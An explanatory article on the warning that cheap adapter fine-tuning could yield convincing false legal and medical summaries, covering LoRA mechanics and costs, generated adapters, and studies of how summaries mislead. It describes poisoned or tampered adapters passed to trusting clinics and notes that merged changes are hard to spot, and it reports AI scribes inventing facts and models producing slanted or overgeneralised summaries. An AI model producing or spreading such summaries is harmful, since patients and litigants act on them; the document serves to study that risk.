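# Cheap fine-tuning and convincing misinformation in legal and medical summaries

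## The warning and what it claims

A large language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to write, translate and summarise. Developers often specialise a model for one kind of text, such as court judgments or clinical papers, by attaching a small trained add-on called an adapter. This is usually done to produce better summaries for lawyers, doctors or researchers, but an adapter might also help someone produce a false summary that looks expert. Afzal, Kumawat and Matthes raised this concern in *Can Smaller LLMs do better?*, which appeared in September 2025.

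The three computer scientists, from the Technical University of Munich, had trained adapters to summarise scientific, medical, legal and news texts. In the paper's ethical statement, they wrote that this method carries a "dual use" risk, because people could use the techniques that make specialisation efficient to produce "convincing misinformation in sensitive areas such as legal or medical summarization". They added that the risk was "not addressed in our current evaluation" and deserves attention wherever such systems come into wider use.

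The team scored its summaries automatically against reference summaries, and two specialists in each field chose between paired summaries on correctness, conciseness and coverage of the source. The team did not try to make a model write a false summary or measure whether a reader would believe one. The warning is a prediction by people who know the method well, but their experiments did not test it directly.

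### Models, adapters and summaries

A language model contains numbers called weights, about eight billion of them in the model that the Munich team adapted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that during training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance when it makes mistakes on its examples. The first round, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens of thousands or more specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round that starts from existing weights and uses a chosen set of examples. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. The Munich team used one of these open-weight models, Llama 3.

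Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, which takes a lot of computing power. With an adapter, the developer freezes the original weights, adds a small set of new ones and trains only those. Afzal and colleagues trained less than 1% of the model's parameters in this way, on at most 1,000 examples from each collection of documents. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Because the original model doesn't change, a user can swap a legal adapter for a medical one or share either with someone else. Prompting, the main alternative, steers the model with written instructions and changes none of the weights.

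Extractive summarising programs copy sentences from the source document (the judgment, statute, trial report or patient note being summarised). Abstractive programs, including the Munich team's models, write new sentences. Freedom to rephrase makes a summary readable, but it also allows statements that the source does not support. Researchers call the degree to which a summary avoids such statements its faithfulness. According to *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023), fine-tuning on a smaller dataset is the most common form of domain adaptation, which means making a general model perform well on one kind of text.

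### Misinformation, disinformation and model error

Writers use "misinformation" in two ways. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, applies it to any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the cause, and treats disinformation as a deliberate kind of misinformation. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, limits misinformation to what a model generates without malicious intent and treats disinformation as separate. Under that narrower definition, the Munich warning would concern disinformation, since it is about misuse. Shao's definition is more useful for summaries because a wrong drug dose misleads a patient just as badly whether or not anyone intended it.

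Unintentional model error is usually called hallucination, which Bengio and colleagues define as inaccurate or misleading output that a system presents as fact. Researchers still have no agreed definition, according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), and the share of papers that define the term at all has fallen steadily since 2021. Research on hallucination also distinguishes factuality errors, which conflict with the facts of the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the source document. This distinction is important for summaries because a summary can be true but unfaithful, for instance when it adds a correct fact about a drug that is not in the trial report.

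### How dual use entered language research

"Dual use" originally described things with both civil and military applications. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, trace the concern to the Manhattan Project, which led to both nuclear power and the atomic bomb, and follow it into biology through the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. By 2004 the term had a second meaning in biology. The Fink Report, from the US National Research Council, applied it to research that others could foreseeably divert to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security, whether or not the military was involved.

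Language research came to the subject late. When Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, searched the field's main archive of papers for words beginning with "ethic", they got three results. They used "dual use" broadly, for harmful consequences that researchers did not intend. One of their examples, close to the Munich warning, is that the techniques for detecting fake product reviews can also be used to write them. Three years later, OpenAI released its model GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, and held back the larger ones over concerns that included fake news, as it explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

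In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) defined dual use more narrowly, as the malicious reuse of research products whose makers had no harmful intent, and expressly excluded unintended secondary harms. They objected that Hovy and Spruit's wording leaves out malicious reuse, which seems a little unfair given Hovy and Spruit's example of fake reviews. Of the 48 people working in the field who completed Kaffee and colleagues' questionnaire, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse of their work.

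Grinbaum and Adomaitis had made both points in the Munich warning by 2023, but separately within one article. They argued that falling fine-tuning prices widen access and so raise the potential for misuse. They also observed that language models can introduce hard-to-detect errors into legal texts and medical statements, which they described as an unintended by-product of how the models work. Afzal and colleagues combined these points, warning that cheap fine-tuning could be used deliberately to produce false legal and medical text. The earlier article is a philosophical argument without data, so it provides no evidence for the combined claim.

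Warnings like this are common in ethics statements. Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, collected 1,580 ethics statements from papers published in 2022 and 2023 and found misuse and misinformation among the most frequent concerns. Most of the statements were disclaimers, however, and over a third of the papers identified no ethical issue. By that standard the Munich team was unusually specific, naming a technique, two fields and a type of harm. It also did not simply reuse the ethics statement from *AdaptEval* (2024), an earlier study of domain adaptation for summaries, which has nearly the same wording in places but doesn't mention dual use. Yet the Munich team released all its training scripts and trained models, and announced this in the same statement as the warning. In 2019, OpenAI had instead withheld its full GPT-2 model for several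 months because of concerns about misuse.

*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports a survey of 23 specialists in text generation. One respondent called the question about negative effects ridiculous and asked what the negative effects of matches or a hammer might be. This is a reasonable objection, because almost anything can be misused, and an imagined misuse does not make a technology especially dangerous. Grinbaum and Adomaitis consider the same point with a kitchen knife, and suggest reserving the "dual use" label for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. The Munich warning does not yet meet that standard, because Afzal and colleagues demonstrated nothing about harm.

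### Why law and medicine

The warning calls legal and medical summarisation sensitive but gives no other reason for choosing them. The choice is still easy to defend, because source documents in these fields tend to be long. In the test sets that Afzal and colleagues assembled, the average medical article ran to about 6,060 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes as units) and the average legal case to about 4,280, against 510 for a news story. People want a summary of a long document because they don't have time to read it, so they are unlikely to check the summary against it. Length does vary within a field. The American bills in one of their legal training sets averaged little more than 1,000 tokens, about as long as the scientific papers in their test set.

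Even a reader with time to check a summary may lack the training. The Munich team had licensed physicians judge its medical summaries and master's students in the relevant subject judge the rest. A patient reading a summary of a drug trial, or a tenant reading a summary of a housing judgment, usually has no such expert at hand, but may still act on it by stopping a medicine or letting a deadline pass. In van Miltenburg's survey, one respondent thought that reliance on AI summaries could erode people's ability to evaluate long or difficult texts, and another worried that patients in medical settings could die after poorly informed decisions. These are the opinions of a small group that van Miltenburg presumes to be unrepresentative, and they concern AI text in general.

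### Three routes to harm

A false summary from a fine-tuned model can reach its reader in different ways, and the route affects what counts as evidence and who could prevent the harm.

The most straightforward case is direct misuse. Someone adapts a model and uses it to write and publish misleading summaries, say of vaccine trials or of a ruling on voting rights, knowingly deceiving readers. Bengio and colleagues would class this as malicious use.

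With a tampered model, the deception happens earlier, when someone alters a model or an adapter, perhaps by training it on poisoned data (examples deliberately made false or harmful), and passes it to users who trust it. A clinic or law firm might then circulate false summaries in good faith. Adapters are well suited to this kind of tampering because people can share them separately from the model, and recipients can't easily tell what an adapter does by inspecting its numbers.

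Misinformation can arise without anyone intending it. A hospital might train an adapter on good data for a good purpose and end up with a model that sounds like a specialist but gets facts wrong. Bengio and colleagues would call this a malfunction. Shao mentions real errors of this general type, though none involves an adapter: OpenAI's transcription system Whisper fabricated content in transcripts of medical conversations, and invented citations have appeared in legal filings.

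The Munich team wrote of "misuse", which best fits direct misuse but can also cover a tampered model. Neither Kaffee and colleagues' definition of dual use nor Hovy and Spruit's includes honest error. Honest error is still worth considering because readers often cannot tell whether a false summary came from direct misuse, tampering or honest error, and the remedies differ a great deal. A hospital can test an adapter before using it and may catch tampering or honest error that way, but its tests cannot stop a stranger from publishing false summaries online.

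### Four claims to test

The warning is stated too briefly to confirm or refute. It depends on four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Adaptation is cheap.** The small share of trained parameters and the modest number of examples in the Munich study point this way. But the team worked with ready-made collections of honest summaries, and the cost of a well-meant adapter need not equal the cost of a harmful one. Skill and access to hardware count as well as money.

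2. **An adapted model can produce false summaries.** In a weak sense this is hardly in doubt, since language models make mistakes with or without adapters. Direct misuse and tampering require more: the adapter has to make the model produce a chosen falsehood reliably, in text that otherwise reads like a competent summary.

3. **Adaptation makes false summaries more convincing than other means do.** The warning only implies this, and most of its importance hangs on it. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the danger that a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Someone who wants a false summary can prompt an unaltered model, or write the thing by hand. If the results are as persuasive, adapters have changed little except perhaps the volume. "Convincing" also needs an object, because a text that fools a patient may not fool a cardiologist.

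4. **Existing checks miss them.** A false summary does less harm if an editor, a clinician or a piece of software catches it first. Here the research itself has a gap. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) found that work on detecting misinformation typically relies on social media posts and health news, while work on detecting errors concentrates on clinical text and medical reports. A deliberately false summary of a clinical document has the intent of the one and the form of the other, so a good score on either task says little about whether a detector would catch it.

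## How adapters are trained and what they cost

LoRA adapters are cheap mainly because of a piece of linear algebra. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021). They suspected that adapting a model to a new task requires a much simpler change than the model's size suggests.

### How LoRA works

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called vectors, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer it multiplies the vectors by large grids of weights, called matrices. If x is a vector going into a layer and W is one of these matrices, the output is Wx. Hu and colleagues froze W and added a small correction to the output:

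h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

A and B are thin matrices. If W has d rows and k columns, A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The developer chooses r, which is called the rank. The product BA has the same shape as W, but it contains only r independent patterns. Each row of A measures how strongly the input matches one pattern, and the corresponding column of B determines what to add to the output when it does. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, even though the full rank of its matrices was as high as 12,288.

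The factor α/r controls the size of the correction. The developer sets α once, and dividing by r lets them change the rank without retuning everything else. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains why this works. BA is a sum of r terms, and on average the first training step changes each of them by the same amount. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so early training looks almost the same at every rank. The similarity was so strong that the researchers worried a bug was preventing the rank setting from taking effect.

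Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, and the model behaves exactly as it did before. The developer supplies pairs of source documents and reference summaries, and the training program adjusts A and B to maximise this total over all the pairs:

Σ log P(next token of the summary | source document, summary so far)

Training teaches the model to give a high probability to each token of the reference summary. *Small Is Enough* (2026), which describes adapters that imitate a user's writing style, counts only the tokens of the desired answer, so the adapter learns to write the answer and not the input. The formula doesn't compare the summary with the facts, so the procedure is the same whether or not the reference summaries are accurate.

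Most of the saving is in memory. For each weight it adjusts during training, a computer stores a gradient (the direction in which to move the weight), and the usual optimiser, Adam, also stores two running averages. Frozen weights need none of this. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and made training about 25% faster.

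After training, the developer can add BA to W. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original. To switch tasks, the developer subtracts BA and adds the product from another adapter. The adapters can also stay separate, and one server can keep many of them in memory beside a single copy of the model. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes this way, compared with 35 terabytes as complete models.

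A recipient can see that a separate adapter is an addition to the model. Once the adapter is merged, the recipient has an ordinary model file and would have to compare it with the original to find the change.

### Counting the weights

Afzal and colleagues adapted Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. Each layer includes an attention block, which relates each token to the tokens before it. The block has four matrices. The query and output matrices are 4096 by 4096, and the key and value matrices are 4096 by 1024.

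For a matrix with k inputs and d outputs, LoRA trains r × (k + d) weights. At rank 64, that gives:

- query and output: 64 × (4096 + 4096) = 524,288 each
- key and value: 64 × (4096 + 1024) = 327,680 each
- one layer: 1,703,936
- all 32 layers: 54,525,952

A full query matrix contains 16,777,216 weights, so LoRA trains 1/32 as many for that matrix. Across the whole model, the share falls to 0.67% because most of the weights are outside the attention blocks and get no adapter. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the adapter takes up about 109 megabytes and the full model about 16 gigabytes.

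This difference determines what hardware training needs. Full fine-tuning commonly uses around 16 bytes of memory per weight, or almost 130 gigabytes for this model, plus memory for the text being processed. The Munich team used A100 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) with 80 gigabytes each. LoRA needs 16 gigabytes for the frozen model, less than one gigabyte for the adapter and its running averages, and some working space, so it fits comfortably on one of these GPUs.

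### Other kinds of adapter

Adapter designs before LoRA put small extra networks, known as bottleneck adapters, between the model's existing parts. Each one reduces the vector to a few numbers, transforms them and expands the result again. These networks have few weights, but the model has to run them one after another, which takes time, whereas a merged LoRA causes no delay. Hu and colleagues measured the delay from bottleneck adapters on a version of GPT-2. The adapters made the model 21% to 30% slower for a single short request, but only 2% or 3% slower when it processed 32 longer requests together.

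Most later methods keep the frozen model and change the form of the correction:

- **(IA)³** trains vectors that scale some of the model's internal signals up or down. It adds no new matrices, and Afzal and colleagues note that it is not strictly an adapter.
- **AdaLoRA** starts from LoRA but spreads the rank unevenly, keeping more patterns in the matrices where they help most and removing them elsewhere.
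- **LoHA** trains two LoRA-style products and multiplies them entry by entry, which allows a more complex correction for twice as many weights.
- **LoKr** builds a large matrix out of scaled copies of a small one. Two 64-by-64 matrices, with 8,192 weights between them, are enough to cover a 4096-by-4096 matrix.
- **OFT** multiplies the original matrix by a rotation instead of adding something to it, which preserves the angles between the patterns the model has already learned.

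Afzal and colleagues trained all of these, along with LoRA, on Llama-3-8B. The number of weights trained varies by a factor of more than 100 across the methods. The file sizes below assume 16 bits per weight.

| Method | Trained weights | Share of model | Approximate file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (IA)³ | 786,432 | 0.0098% | 1.6 MB |
| LoKr | 786,432 | 0.0098% | 1.6 MB |
| OFT | 17,825,792 | 0.2215% | 36 MB |
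| LoRA | 54,525,952 | 0.6744% | 109 MB |
| AdaLoRA | 54,534,144 | 0.6745% | 109 MB |
| LoHA | 109,051,904 | 1.3398% | 218 MB |

LoHA is an exception to the team's statement that it trained less than 1% of the model. It was also the only method that did not rank first on any of the 14 document collections, while LoKr, with under a hundredth as many trained weights, ranked first on three. A larger adapter is not necessarily better, and a useful one can be small enough to email.

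QLoRA trains an ordinary LoRA but saves memory on the frozen model by storing it at 4 bits per weight instead of 16. The frozen weights of an eight-billion-weight model then take roughly 4 to 6 gigabytes, depending on how many layers stay at higher precision, so a good gaming computer can handle the training. The rounding makes the frozen weights slightly less exact, and the adapter trains on top of the rounded version.

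### When a small adapter is enough

The low price of adapters matters more if they work as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines, an AI company, compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching separately for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every condition. On small and medium-sized collections of instructions and reasoning problems, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and reached the same final result.

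This held under two conditions. First, the adapter had to cover all of the model's layers, especially the large blocks that follow attention and contain most of the weights. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse, even when a higher rank gave them as many trained weights. Second, the adapter needed enough capacity for the training data. Learning slowed when the dataset was too large for it. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when each training step used very many examples.

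Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, studied much larger training jobs in programming and mathematics, including one with about 20 billion tokens. LoRA learned less of the new subject than full fine-tuning did but preserved more of the model's other abilities. The two studies are compatible, since 20 billion tokens is closer to the scale of pre-training than to the jobs where Thinking Machines found the methods equal.

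Training a legal or medical summariser is a small job by this standard. Thinking Machines cites an earlier finding that neural networks can store about two bits of information per weight, and estimates that a typical training text contains about one bit per token. The rank-64 adapter could therefore hold roughly 109 million bits. The Munich team's longest legal training summaries, which covered European Union laws, averaged 1,054 tokens, so 1,000 of them contain around one million bits, or about a hundredth of what the adapter could hold. The two-bit figure is a ceiling from long training on artificial data, so the true margin is probably smaller, but the figure would have to be about 100 times too high for capacity to be the obstacle. The same arithmetic applies to 1,000 false summaries, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on them would produce convincing falsehoods about documents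 it had never seen.

The Munich team attached its adapters only to the attention blocks, which Thinking Machines found to be the weaker choice, so the Munich results may understate what a cheap adapter can do. Covering every layer at rank 64 would still mean training only about 175 million weights, around 2% of the model, and storing a 350-megabyte file.

For this kind of training, however, "the same result" refers only to how well a model predicted the training text, which is what Thinking Machines measured. It did not have anyone read the model's output. Neither study tested summaries of judgments or clinical papers.

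### What a training run costs in 2026

The hourly price of computing has risen recently. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a one-year rental contract for an H100, a widely used AI chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Every type of GPU had sold out for immediate rental. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) reports that by the autumn, prices without a long contract were mostly between $2 and $7 an hour, with a market median near $3.39. Narahari was writing for a company that rents out GPUs, but other figures are in the same range. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, gives $5.97 an hour per chip for prepaid time at Amazon.

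Even so, a single run costs very little because it is so short. The number of arithmetic operations roughly indicates how long it takes. By Thinking Machines' count, full fine-tuning takes three rounds of multiplication for each weight matrix: one to compute the output, one to pass the error back through the network and one to work out how to change the matrix. LoRA skips nearly all of the third round, so it needs a little over two-thirds as much computation, or about 32 billion operations per token for a model with eight billion weights.

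The longest training documents in the Munich study came from American civil rights lawsuits and averaged about 11,200 tokens, including their summaries. Five passes through 1,000 of them, as in the study, total 56 million tokens. An H100 running at just under a third of its rated speed would finish in about 100 minutes, for less than $6 at the median price. The same job with American bills, which are much shorter, would take around 11 minutes and cost about 60 cents. On the same assumptions, training the team's whole set of adapters, with six methods and 14 collections, would take about 33 hours and cost about $110.

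These estimates leave out failed attempts, testing and the time to set up the machine, so the total could easily be several times higher. A student, a small law firm or a lone propagandist could still afford it. Even if rental prices doubled, a job that costs $6 today would cost only $12.

Training an adapter also takes less skill than it used to. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA is consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, which makes one important setting much easier to choose. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to the company's free training software, explains how to reproduce the results. Customers can also upload their examples to hosted services, which run the training and charge by the amount of text. A coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs) can do much of the remaining work, but the user still has to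 decide what the adapter should do and recognise when it has failed.

### Adapters without a training run

A newer approach needs no separate training run for each adapter. It uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. Its developers train the hypernetwork once, at some expense, and anyone with a copy can then use it to generate adapters.

In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) built a hypernetwork that takes a plain-language description of a task and returns a LoRA adapter. According to The Decoder's *new method adapts language models without training*, the hypernetwork was trained on 479 tasks and can produce an adapter for a task it has never seen. The company behind it, Sakana AI, wants to let people without technical training specialise a model. *LoRA Adapters On Tap* reports that a seven-billion-weight model averaged 60.0% on eight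 standard tests without an adapter, 73.9% with a generated one and 75.8% with conventional adapters. On a larger set of tests, the generated adapters averaged 67.7%, compared with 60.6% for putting the task description in the prompt, so in this case the adapters helped more than a simple instruction did.

The same group's *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) generates adapters from documents instead of tasks. Its hypernetwork takes a document and returns an adapter that lets the model answer questions about the text without being given it again. The researchers trained the hypernetwork to reduce the difference between the answers of two copies of a model, one with the document in its prompt and the other with only the generated adapter. This took around 3.2 million texts and eight GPUs. Afterwards, generating an adapter took less than a second, compared with 40 seconds or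 more for training one on the document directly. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* explains that the hypernetwork's training has to be done only once. The company has released its code, so others don't have to repeat that training.

Generating an adapter is fast, but a model that relies on one is less accurate than a model that reads the text. On short encyclopedia passages, the model with a generated adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got by reading the text. On questions about scientific papers, which are longer and more like the documents in a legal or medical summary, it reached only about 54%. When Charakorn and colleagues generated an adapter from a single line of unrelated text, the model's score on general questions fell by about half.

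Derehag (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, examined questions that a model answered correctly when it could read the passage but got wrong with the adapter. In 46% of these cases, the wrong answer was the right answer to a different question about the same passage, compared with 10% for a model without access to the passage. In a summary of a drug trial, this kind of error might mean giving the placebo group's result for the treatment group. Such a mistake is hard to notice because the number does appear in the source. Derehag tested question answering, not summarising, so it is uncertain how often a summary would contain the same error.

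He also found that accuracy dropped further when he combined adapters from several documents, but stayed fairly stable when the model read the documents as text. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) offer one possible reason in *Latent Merger*. Adapters trained separately on different documents change the model in almost unrelated directions, but generated adapters resemble each other much more. Results about ordinary LoRA adapters may therefore not apply to generated ones. The method is still spreading. *vSFT* (2026) mentions versions for collections of program code and for the skills of AI agents, and itself uses generated adapters to let an agent learn from spoken or written feedback.

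Document adapters currently offer little help with direct misuse. Someone who wants a summary based on a misleading text can paste that text into the prompt, and the model will follow it more accurately than it would through a generated adapter. Adapters could matter more for tampering, since they can carry a document's content into someone else's model without the text appearing in the prompt. None of these studies tried such tampering or trained a hypernetwork on false material.

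### Costs that have not fallen

Preparing training examples adds to the expense of computing. The Munich team could train on 1,000 examples per collection because other people had already written and published the summaries. A hospital that wants summaries of its own discharge notes has no such collection. It would need staff who can read the notes, write good summaries and remove patients' details, and cheaper GPUs don't make that work any faster. Text-to-LoRA doesn't need examples of the new task, but it relies on what its hypernetwork learned from earlier tasks.

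Checking the output is expensive too. Afzal and colleagues paid their specialists €16 an hour to compare summaries. The 25 medical articles in this evaluation averaged about 4,500 words each, so reading them once at a normal pace takes about eight hours. For the team's two physicians, that comes to around €250, not including time to read the summaries. This is more than twice the estimated computing cost of all the adapters in the study combined, and most physicians would charge far more than €16 an hour. One expert isn't really enough, because the paired specialists chose the same summary only 74.5% of the time.

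These costs are highest for honest developers. A clinic has to know whether its summaries are correct before anyone relies on them, while someone spreading false summaries only needs them to look correct and can skip most of the checking. They still need suitable examples, however, and the public collections that made the Munich adapters so cheap consist of genuine summaries. The estimate of a few dollars therefore covers the computing for a harmful adapter but not the preparation of its data.

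An adapter also does not help a summary reach readers. Whoever publishes false summaries still needs a website, an account or a publication that people read and trust, and building that trust can take much longer than a training run. Similarly, uploading a tampered 109-megabyte adapter costs almost nothing, but the adapter does no harm until someone chooses to install it.

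## The ways a summary can mislead

A summary can mislead by inventing a fact or an authority, altering a fact, or claiming more than its source supports. It can also mislead without a false statement, by leaving out something important or selecting true facts that favour one side. Ordinary models do all of these without anyone training them to. Most measurements so far come from such models, so they describe the background level of misleading summaries, not what an adapter trained to mislead would add.

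### Five forms

A summary can contain an invented fact or authority that is not in the source. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test for legal AI systems, gives the example of a model citing Article 1300 of China's Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues audited three commercial AI scribes, which turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who trusted the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

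An altered fact is a real one that the summary has changed, often the outcome of a case, a dose, a date or the identity of a party. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of AI for judicial work, includes a false summary of a Supreme Court decision about a mortgage. The court had rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back, but in the summary it upheld that reasoning. One of the scribes that Fox and colleagues audited halved a dose of paracetamol, recording one 500 mg tablet at a time when the doctor had said up to two. Fine-tuned models also alter facts. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which covers reports of operations to remove blood clots in stroke patients, the most common error was getting the side of the affected vessel wrong, and one summary described a successful operation as unsuccessful.

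A summary can be correct in everything it says and still omit something the reader needs. Another summary of the Korean mortgage decision correctly states that the contract was void because one party lacked the capacity to make decisions. It leaves out the evidence for that finding and the Supreme Court's criticism of the lower court, so a lawyer would learn the result but not whether it applies to a client. In a case from the scribe audit, the doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained the doctor's advice and no diagnosis.

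A summary can overgeneralise a limited finding or state it with false certainty. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), which tests answers to questions about Canadian case law, describes an answer that presented a minority opinion as binding law. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give a medical example. A trial had found the drug dulaglutide better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, without mentioning the 26-week period or the placebo comparison.

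In slanted selection, every sentence is true but the choice of facts favours one side. A summary of a housing judgment might list every rent payment the tenant missed and none of the repairs the landlord failed to make. Medical researchers have long studied a version of this in human writing, which they call "spin". The forms of spin classified in *Moderate to high levels of spin in studies*, a review of shoulder surgery research, include leaving out adverse events and reporting mainly the outcomes that make a treatment look good.

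These forms overlap. Leaving out the words "in patients over 65" is an omission, and the result is an overgeneralisation.

### One trial, several summaries

An invented trial makes the differences easier to see. Suppose 20,000 adults at high risk of stroke take either a new drug or a placebo for two years, with these results:

| Per 1,000 patients | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes | 20 | 10 |
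| Severe bleeding | 5 | 15 |

An accurate summary could read, "Over two years, the drug reduced strokes from 20 to 10 per 1,000 high-risk patients but increased severe bleeding from 5 to 15 per 1,000." For every 1,000 people treated, the drug prevents ten strokes and causes ten severe bleeds, so the combined total stays at 25. Whether the drug is worth taking depends on how much harm the strokes and bleeds do, and on which the patient is more likely to have.

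Another version reads: "In this two-year trial of high-risk adults, the drug halves strokes. Ten in every 1,000 patients who took it had a stroke, compared with 20 in every 1,000 who took a placebo." Checking each sentence against the trial report would reveal no errors, but a patient who read only this summary would not know that the drug triples the risk of severe bleeding. An opponent of the drug could instead report that it "triples severe bleeding" and leave out the reduction in strokes.

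A summary can mention both outcomes and still mislead, as in "The drug halved strokes, while severe bleeding rose by one percentage point." Strokes also changed by one percentage point, from 2% to 1%. The two changes look very unequal because the summary gives the benefit as a proportion and the harm as a difference.

The same trial can illustrate the other forms:

| Form | Wording | Problem |
|---|---|---|
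| Invented fact | "The drug also prevented heart attacks." | The trial did not record heart attacks. |
| Altered fact | "Severe bleeding fell from 15 to 5 per 1,000." | The figures are real, but the groups are the wrong way round. |
| Omission | "Strokes fell from 20 to 10 per 1,000." | The bleeding is missing. |
| Overgeneralisation | "The drug is a safe way to prevent strokes." | The trial found a serious harm and covered only high-risk adults for two years. |
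| Slanted selection | "The drug halved strokes, while severe bleeding rose by one percentage point." | Both statements are true, but the measures differ. |

Whether omissions amount to slanted selection depends on the pattern of what is left out. A single missing result may be a mistake, but a summary that drops every harm and keeps every benefit is slanted, whatever the reason.

### The Swiss role study

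Slant is hard to measure because no single sentence is wrong. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) tried to measure it in summaries of 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions, half in criminal law and half in private law. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B each summarised every decision four times, producing 1,600 summaries. For criminal cases, each model wrote one summary as a judge, one as a prosecutor, one as a defence lawyer and one with no role. For private cases, lawyers for the two parties replaced the prosecutor and the defence lawyer.

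The prompts followed Swiss professional norms. Judges had to be impartial, and prosecutors had to consider evidence on both sides. A party's lawyers had to present the arguments that helped their client and answer likely objections.

Two other models, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek, scored the results. The process began with a list of the relevant facts and legal reasoning in each judgment. The scoring models labelled each item as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for one party: the defendant in criminal cases and the plaintiff in private ones. They then checked which items appeared in each summary. The favourability score is:

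share of favourable items included − share of unfavourable items included

A score of 0.05 therefore means that a summary included favourable items five percentage points more often than unfavourable ones.

Summaries written for one side included fewer facts than those written as a judge or with no role. Lack of space doesn't explain this, since o1's defence summaries averaged 670 words, while its criminal summaries with no role averaged 337. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read nine summaries for each of ten cases. They overwhelmingly judged the partisan summaries favourable to the side they were written for. In criminal cases, they judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries.

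The favourability scores are much less striking. These are the scores for facts in criminal cases, where a positive number favours the defendant:

| Summary written as | Scored by GPT-4o | Scored by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| Judge | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| Defence lawyer | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| Prosecutor | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Human expert, for a law blog | 0.012 | 0.041 |

The defence summaries favoured the defendant by only one to four percentage points. The experts' blog summaries had the same scores, and summaries with no role scored higher. In private law, GPT-4o's scores showed summaries for the plaintiff slightly favouring the plaintiff, and DeepSeek's scores showed the opposite. The clearest difference was in legal reasoning, where defence summaries scored about seven points higher than prosecutor summaries in criminal cases.

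Cho and colleagues also had a model rate bias from 0 to 10. Summaries for a party scored about half a point higher than the judge's, which seems to support the main claim, but the judge's summaries themselves averaged 6.5. The rating counted points that were in the blog summary but missing from the other one, so a neutral summary could get a high bias score by choosing different points.

Trained readers noticed a slant that barely shows in the favourability scores, which record whether a fact appears but not its position in the summary or the argument built around it. The partisan prompts asked for arguments and rebuttals, and a lawyer would probably recognise the result as advocacy straight away. There is also little human evidence. The annotators read only five criminal cases, and their agreement on favourability was moderate for those (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and weaker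 for private law (0.28).

The study shows that a written instruction can make a model produce a recognisably one-sided summary of a judgment. It is weaker evidence that the model hides unfavourable facts. It provides no direct evidence about adapters, because Cho and colleagues used prompting, not fine-tuning. They did not test whether readers who were unaware of the role would mistake such a summary for a neutral one.

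### How often models overgeneralise research

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of three things:

- described a whole category without a number or a specific group, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- put a past result into the present tense
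- turned a finding into a recommendation

A summary overgeneralised if it contained a conclusion of this kind and the original did not. The rates for newer models on 100 medical abstracts varied widely:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
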